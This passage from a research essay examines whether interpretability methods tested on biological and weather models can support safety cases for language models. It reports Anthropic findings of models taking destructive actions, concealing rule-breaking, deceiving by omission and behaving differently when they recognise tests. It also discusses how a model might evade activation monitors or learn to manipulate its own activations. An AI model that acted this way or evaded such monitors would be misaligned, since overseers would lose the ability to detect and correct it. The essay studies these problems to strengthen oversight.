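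Agreement was much weaker for specific genes. For the 33,301 gene pairs in both circuits, the models agreed on the direction of the effect 66.3 percent of the time. However, removing a feature usually weakens the later feature in both models, in 65.5 percent of scGPT's edges and 80 to 89 percent of Geneformer's. If gene pairs follow the same proportions, unrelated circuits would agree 59 to 62 percent of the time. A claim that two processes are linked might carry over from Geneformer to scGPT, but a claim about how strongly one gene affects another would not.

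### What to show before extending a claim

Trott considers the objection that automated tools may soon analyse every new model from scratch, so nobody will need to extend findings from one model to another. But researchers would still need to decide when two of the resulting circuits count as the same, and that would be harder if the automated search depended on the seed.

To test whether other DNA models share Evo 2's prophage feature, researchers would have to define it by function, as a feature that responds to the layout of CRISPR arrays, because its number, 19746, identifies it only within one dictionary. They would first train a second dictionary on Evo 2 to see whether the feature reappears. They would then look for a counterpart in a model with different training data and a different architecture, since models that share either one can agree for that reason alone, and check that an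 untrained copy lacks it. Finally, they would repeat the scrambling experiments and remove the feature from both models to see whether their predictions change in the same way.

A test can succeed even if the two models' activations differ. Evo 2 can detect a repeat only once it recurs, but Nucleotide Transformer uses context from both sides of each position, so a feature with the same function should be active from the first copy of the repeat.

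## What the evidence means for safety cases based on interpretability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several British industries already use them, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI. There, a developer first lists the outcomes that must not happen, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers. The developer then argues that the system's parts and their interactions are unlikely to cause those outcomes. The probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use must stay below a threshold, such as 0.1 percent.

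Clymer and colleagues describe four ways to argue that an AI system is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would prevent it from causing one, it reliably behaves well even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Interpretability can serve as a safeguard if it detects dangerous reasoning while the model runs. It can also support the argument from good behaviour by showing that a model isn't pretending to be well behaved until it gets a chance to do harm.

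In 2024, Clymer and colleagues rated the practicality of both uses as weak to moderate. Their main concern was the tools' resolution, because a developer who wants to show that no dangerous reasoning happens anywhere in a model has to rule out reasoning too fine for the tools to detect.

### From sketches to system cards

Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, gives a more detailed version. ASL-4 was Anthropic's label for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. In the interpretability sketch, the developer trains an SAE, looks for features linked to deception or harmful plans, and monitors them while the model is in use. The developer also steers features to test whether the model behaves differently when it classifies its situation as a test. To check the whole method, one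 team trains models to misbehave and another tries to detect the misbehavior.

The post stated that this was not a finished case. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, an Alignment Forum discussion of the post, quotes the post's conclusion that none of the sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

A complete safety case followed in 2025, when Anthropic ran a pilot on the risk of its own model pursuing misaligned goals. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work on Claude Opus 4, which produced a 60-page report covering nine pathways to catastrophic harm. By August 2026 the argument had become a set of numbered claims. Claim 3 in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models,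 experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment.

Anthropic publishes an alignment assessment in each model's system card, and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability in that assessment. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic monitored feature activations to investigate cases where the model had deceived by omission. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it used SAE features alongside attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

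Later cards relied more heavily on these tools. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that picked out training transcripts with extreme internal readings. According to *Section 4a*, a companion summary, the tools regularly found signs of rule-breaking and concealment during bad behaviour, even when the model's written reasoning showed none. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware it was crossing a line.

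Most of these findings indicate that something is wrong with the model, which is easier to support than a claim that nothing is wrong. If a readout suggests concealment during a destructive action, investigators can check the transcript and confirm that something went wrong. A safety case often depends on inferring that a problem is absent because the readout didn't detect it. That inference holds only if the readout would have detected the problem had it been present.

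### Five premises

To get from a clean readout to a safe model, a developer needs five premises:

1. The model represents the dangerous property, such as an intention to deceive, in a form that the method can read.
2. The readout tracks something that the model uses.
3. Interventions confirm this, because changing what the readout measures changes the behaviour as predicted.
4. The developer knows how often the readout misses the property and how often it raises a false alarm.
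5. All of this holds for the new model and for the situations it will meet.

The argument depends on all five premises, so moderate confidence in each isn't enough. If each premise is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

### A readable property that the model uses

Some properties are easier to read from scientific models than others. Researchers can predict protein contacts from attention without training a probe, but probes on genomic models recover little about DNA methylation. Researchers found out which properties were easy to read only by checking against labels, and nobody has such labels for a language model's real intentions.

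Even getting examples is hard. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* raises this problem for what Grosse's sketch calls features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. Under the sketch's rule, the developer withdraws the model if such features activate more than a handful of times in use, so they must almost never activate in normal operation. But a dictionary generally learns only features that occur in its training data, so the developer has to produce the dangerous intention outside normal operation.

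Telling the model to misbehave probably won't produce the harmful behaviour needed to train the dictionary, because a safe model should refuse to take catastrophic actions. Goldowsky-Dill suggests training the dictionary on the model before its safety training, or on harmful transcripts that the model did not write. Either way, the developer has to hope that the features transfer to the model's own behaviour. A reply defending the sketch agrees that this is an open problem. It suggests triggering an alarm only if features for a harmful intention are active and features that attribute the intention to a fictional character are not.

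The second premise is less well supported in scientific models. Probes often succeed on untrained networks, even though these have learned nothing they could use. Geneformer's attention agrees with a database of gene regulation, but adding it to simple gene statistics does not usefully improve predictions of what happens after a gene is silenced. In GraphCast, a feature that follows the model's mesh affects the forecast although it has no physical meaning.

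The mesh feature is the most worrying of these for a safety case. A developer who searches for features called "deception" or "harmful plan" starts from human concepts, and could miss a feature that affects dangerous behaviour but matches none of them. Clymer and colleagues raise the similar possibility that a model could reason about a weapon indirectly, without ever triggering the tools that look for thoughts about weapons.

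A developer would have to rank features by their effect on behaviour, whatever their labels, and then work out what the important ones do. Looking only at unlabelled features would not be enough. When Kendiukhov traced every active feature in one layer of Geneformer, 8 of the 20 with the most connections had no label in the biological databases. About half of all Geneformer's features have no label, so highly connected features seem no less likely than others to have a label.

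### What an intervention can confirm

Even a successful intervention may not show that a model uses a feature, because the edit can create a route to the output that the model did not use before. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example of this in language models.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. The second affects the answer but is always 0 in normal use. A researcher compares an input with the concept, (1, 0), to one without it, (−1, 0), and tests the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two inputs' projections onto v are 1/√2 and −1/√2. Replacing the first projection with the second gives

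(1, 0) − √2 · v = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1).

The second coordinate is now −1, so the answer changes. The direction distinguishes the two inputs and the edit changes the behaviour, but the unedited model never used the concept to produce its answer. A safety monitor built on v would read a coordinate that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

Redundancy can cause the opposite error by hiding the effect of a feature that the model uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask for controls for reconstruction error, inputs that differ only in the relevant meaning, and tests of other pathways, in addition to a successful edit, before accepting a claim about mechanism.

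Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, shows that even a positive result can be hard to interpret. In Opus 4.6, suppressing the internal representations of this awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. One explanation, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, is that the model behaves worse when it thinks the situation is real. If so, the tests underestimated the risk. The other is that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, and that it would become equally suspicious of a real attempt. In that case, the edit disabled a safeguard that works in normal use.

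Steering results from scientific models suggest also testing random changes of the same size. If those also made the model more cooperative with misuse, some of the effect would come simply from disturbing the model. Mowshowitz suggests testing the two explanations directly. One way would be to vary how realistic the misuse attempts are without changing the request, then see whether the model's behaviour depends on the realism or the request.

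A feature's label can also be a poor guide to its effects. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that steering Mythos Preview towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering it towards negative emotions reduced them. Many people would have guessed the reverse. The result is useful only because Anthropic measured the effect instead of relying on the label.

### How many test cases an error rate takes

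A readout does not have to be perfect, because a developer can work around a high error rate if it is known. Biology has at least one good example of a known error rate, from the outside test of Evo 2's prophage feature on 80 genomes. For language models, developers have to make their own test cases, usually by training models to misbehave in known ways (called "model organisms").

Suppose a readout catches all n model organisms in a test. If its real miss rate were p, the chance of catching them all would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after the test. With 10 model organisms, that rate is 26 percent. Lowering it to 10 percent takes 29 model organisms, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299.

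The acceptable miss rate depends on the rest of the safety case. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned in a way that would cause a catastrophe if undetected. If interpretability is the only defence, meeting the 0.1 percent threshold requires a miss rate of at most 1 percent, and therefore 299 model organisms. If other safeguards independently stop 90 percent of what the readout misses, 29 model organisms would be enough.

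Anthropic proposes something like the second arrangement, with interpretability audits, adversarial testing and monitoring after release as largely independent defences. The calculation depends heavily on their independence. If a model recognises tests, it might behave well in the adversarial testing and have unusual activations during the audit, so both defences could fail for the same reason.

The limit on false alarms is even stricter under Grosse's rule. If a model has a billion harmless conversations and the developer withdraws it after more than five activations of a high-concern feature, the feature's false-alarm rate can be no higher than about five in a billion. Showing this would take roughly 600 million harmless conversations without a false alarm. The rule for combining features could reduce false alarms, but each added condition could also cause it to miss a real case.

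Newer tools are harder to evaluate. Mythos Preview's activation verbaliser is a version of the model trained to describe its own activations in words. Its descriptions may be fabricated, so Anthropic treats a concept as solid evidence when it recurs at different positions in the text. This check would catch random mistakes but not a consistent bias, such as a tuned lens can show when it gives the same answer every time.

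Anthropic's measurements for Mythos 5.2 leave a similar gap. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated behavioural tests, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

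An error rate for the pipeline would also help. Anthropic could give the investigator readouts from random features, or from transcripts where the developers already know what drove the model's choice, and count how often the judge still gives a 6. This test would be similar to running an SAE on a network with shuffled weights.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues more broadly that some of the reassuring conclusions in this earlier model's card rest on evaluations that other findings in the same card put in doubt. It does not argue that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Anthropic has already changed one conclusion because of behaviour outside the planned tests. In September 2026, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

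### A new model every few months

Results from scientific models give little reason to assume that a finding will hold under new conditions. Probes for a single pattern in a time series did worse on series that mixed patterns. Setting GraphCast's convection feature to the strength that worked best in six storms made the forecast for a seventh worse on average. In language models, two dictionaries trained on the same activations can share fewer than a third of their features.

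Anthropic published system cards for Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A feature found in one model may be missing from the next model's dictionary, or have a different effect there. Developers can rerun their tools on each model, but they also have to show again that the results mean the same thing, which is harder.

A safety case covers one system, so if a method works on Mythos 5.2, its failure on Geneformer does not matter to the safety case for Mythos 5.2. Failures in biology therefore do not prove that interpretability cannot support a safety case. But the developer still has to show that the method works on Mythos 5.2, and cannot wait for the model to cause a catastrophe to find out. The evidence has to come from model organisms, which are different models with planted faults. Clymer and colleagues rate such tests as moderately strong at best,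 because they depend on analogies that may not hold.

Findings from models deliberately trained to misbehave may not transfer to models that become misaligned during ordinary training. A model trained to insert malware whenever it sees a certain phrase may represent that behaviour in a single direction, whereas misalignment that developed over months of ordinary training could be spread through the network. Goldowsky-Dill thinks model organisms of poisoned training data are feasible, but realistic ones of a scheming model will be difficult to make.

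### Models with nothing to hide

The most important difference between scientific models and language models is that scientific models have no goals and no reason to conceal anything. Most scientific models that researchers have studied are also small, and the dictionaries for ESM-2 suggest that larger models may be easier to interpret in some respects.

But most of the failures reported in scientific models don't involve goals. The logit lens gave misleading results for layers with different coordinates, probes lacked untrained baselines, reconstruction errors inflated the measured effects of ablations, and researchers tested labels on the same genes they had used to create them. These are mistakes in reasoning from a measurement to a conclusion, and they can happen with any network.

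Negative results from language models support this reply. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on SAE features, particularly for kinds of request absent from the training data. The team then gave SAE research lower priority. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar result for steering. On a test of switching a model's output language, plain difference vectors scored 84.5 and vectors built from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the use of SAE features may not explain the whole gap.

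Developers still use SAEs. Anthropic, for example, used SAE features alongside other tools in 2026. Developers could reasonably use probes to detect dangers they already have examples of, and SAEs to look for things nobody thought to label. The first task has a clear baseline to beat. The second is much harder to score, but it is closer to what a safety case needs to support a claim that there is no unknown misalignment.

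However, the reply only justifies carrying over the warnings from scientific models, not the numbers. Kendiukhov found regulatory targets for only 3 of 48 transcription factors, but a developer can't use that result to estimate how often a deception feature will fail in Claude. Some of the failures may not be due to the interpretability methods, since Geneformer may never have learned gene regulation.

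Besides having a vocabulary that makes features easier to name, language models let researchers write two prompts that differ in a single respect and read the answers. So it is quite possible that a method that struggles on proteins would do well on a chatbot.

Concealment by the model would weaken these advantages. In the sketch, Grosse assumes that a model could not learn to manipulate its own activations without being trained to, and concedes that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion proposes a simple test in which Claude is asked to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, to see whether larger models are better at it. Clymer and colleagues suggest a harder test in which a model is fine-tuned to evade the interpretability tools.

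A model doesn't need goals to end up with activity hidden from a monitor. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor raises an alarm, training will favour any activations that produce the same behaviour without setting off the alarm. This is why the sketches tell developers not to train on the features their safety case depends on. Researchers could study the effect in ESM-2 by fine-tuning it so that its predictions stay the same but a probe for zinc fingers no longer detects them. If an SAE or a circuit search still found the zinc fingers, that would help show which tools withstand this kind of training. The experiment would not show what happens when a model understands the monitor and plans around it.

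### Biology as a testing ground

Kendiukhov argues that biological models are better than language models for developing interpretability methods, because researchers can check a circuit against independent data and the models are small enough to study thoroughly. Kendiukhov also thinks the work is safer, because a detailed understanding of general-purpose language models could help people make them more capable.

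In single-cell research, attention looked like a map of gene regulation until Kendiukhov tested whether a simple baseline does as well, whether the interpretation adds anything to that baseline, and whether the result holds in another type of cell. A developer could test a deception monitor in the same way, by comparing it with a classifier that reads only the transcript, checking whether the internal readout adds anything to that classifier, and repeating the test on a different kind of task.

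Outsiders can also check the work. GraphCast's weights are public, as is the dictionary that MacMillan and Ouellette trained on it, so Gu and Last could re-examine the mesh features and correct the first study's interpretation of them. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with Claude's weights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August case on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

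The argument has a weakness, however, because biological data describes cells and proteins, while a safety case needs evidence about what happens inside the model. An accurate interpretation of the model will match the biological data only where the model is right. The smallest ESM-2 model, for example, predicts methionine at the start of most proteins that begin with a different amino acid, so an interpretation that matched the data perfectly would be wrong about the model. Lie detection has the same problem. A lie is a statement that conflicts with what the speaker believes, whether or not the belief is true, so checking a lie detector against the facts would confuse honest mistakes with lies.

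Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a mechanism in a model, because they then know the correct answer about the model itself. Clymer and colleagues describe a test with two language models, one trained to misbehave on a narrow set of inputs and the other harmless. Developers have to identify which is which by examining the models' internals, using only inputs on which both behave the same. In a protein version, one team would fine-tune ESM-2 to mispredict a particular amino acid whenever a rare motif is present, and another would look for the fault without seeing any protein that contains the motif. This would take little compute with a small model, so researchers could train the hundreds of altered models needed to show that a detection method has a low error rate, and could vary how widely the fault is spread through the network.

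If a method failed this test, the failure would need a good explanation before anyone relied on the method for a language model. Even a method that passed would still have to pass on language models, including ones that had some reason to hide the fault. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers and false confidence from partial understanding among the field's unsolved problems and risks.

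### Forecasts that people act on

Scientific models may need safety cases of their own. Gu and Last point out that weather forecasts guide insurance and disaster response, and that forecasting centres are beginning to adopt AI models. An evacuation can depend on whether a model predicts that a cyclone will strengthen quickly.

A safety case for a weather model can rest mostly on its forecasting record. Forecasters can compare forecasts with the actual weather thousands of times a year, and weather models don't recognize tests and change their behavior in response. Interpretability is more useful for rare events, because there are few past cases to score. For example, a feature that tracks convection might show that a model has detected a strengthening storm but is underestimating its effect.

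Gu and Last do not yet offer a working audit. They say researchers still have to test other hazards and forecasting models to see whether the same features recur. They also propose testing whether a feature's activity before steering predicts how much correction the storm forecast needs. If it does, forecasters could use that activity as a warning without editing the model.

An auditor also couldn't assume that a model is reliable if its important features have physical meanings. GraphCast's mesh feature is a counterexample. For an evacuation decision, it would be more useful to know how much the model underestimated the pressure drop in past storms, compared with direct observations rather than ERA5, which also underestimates it.
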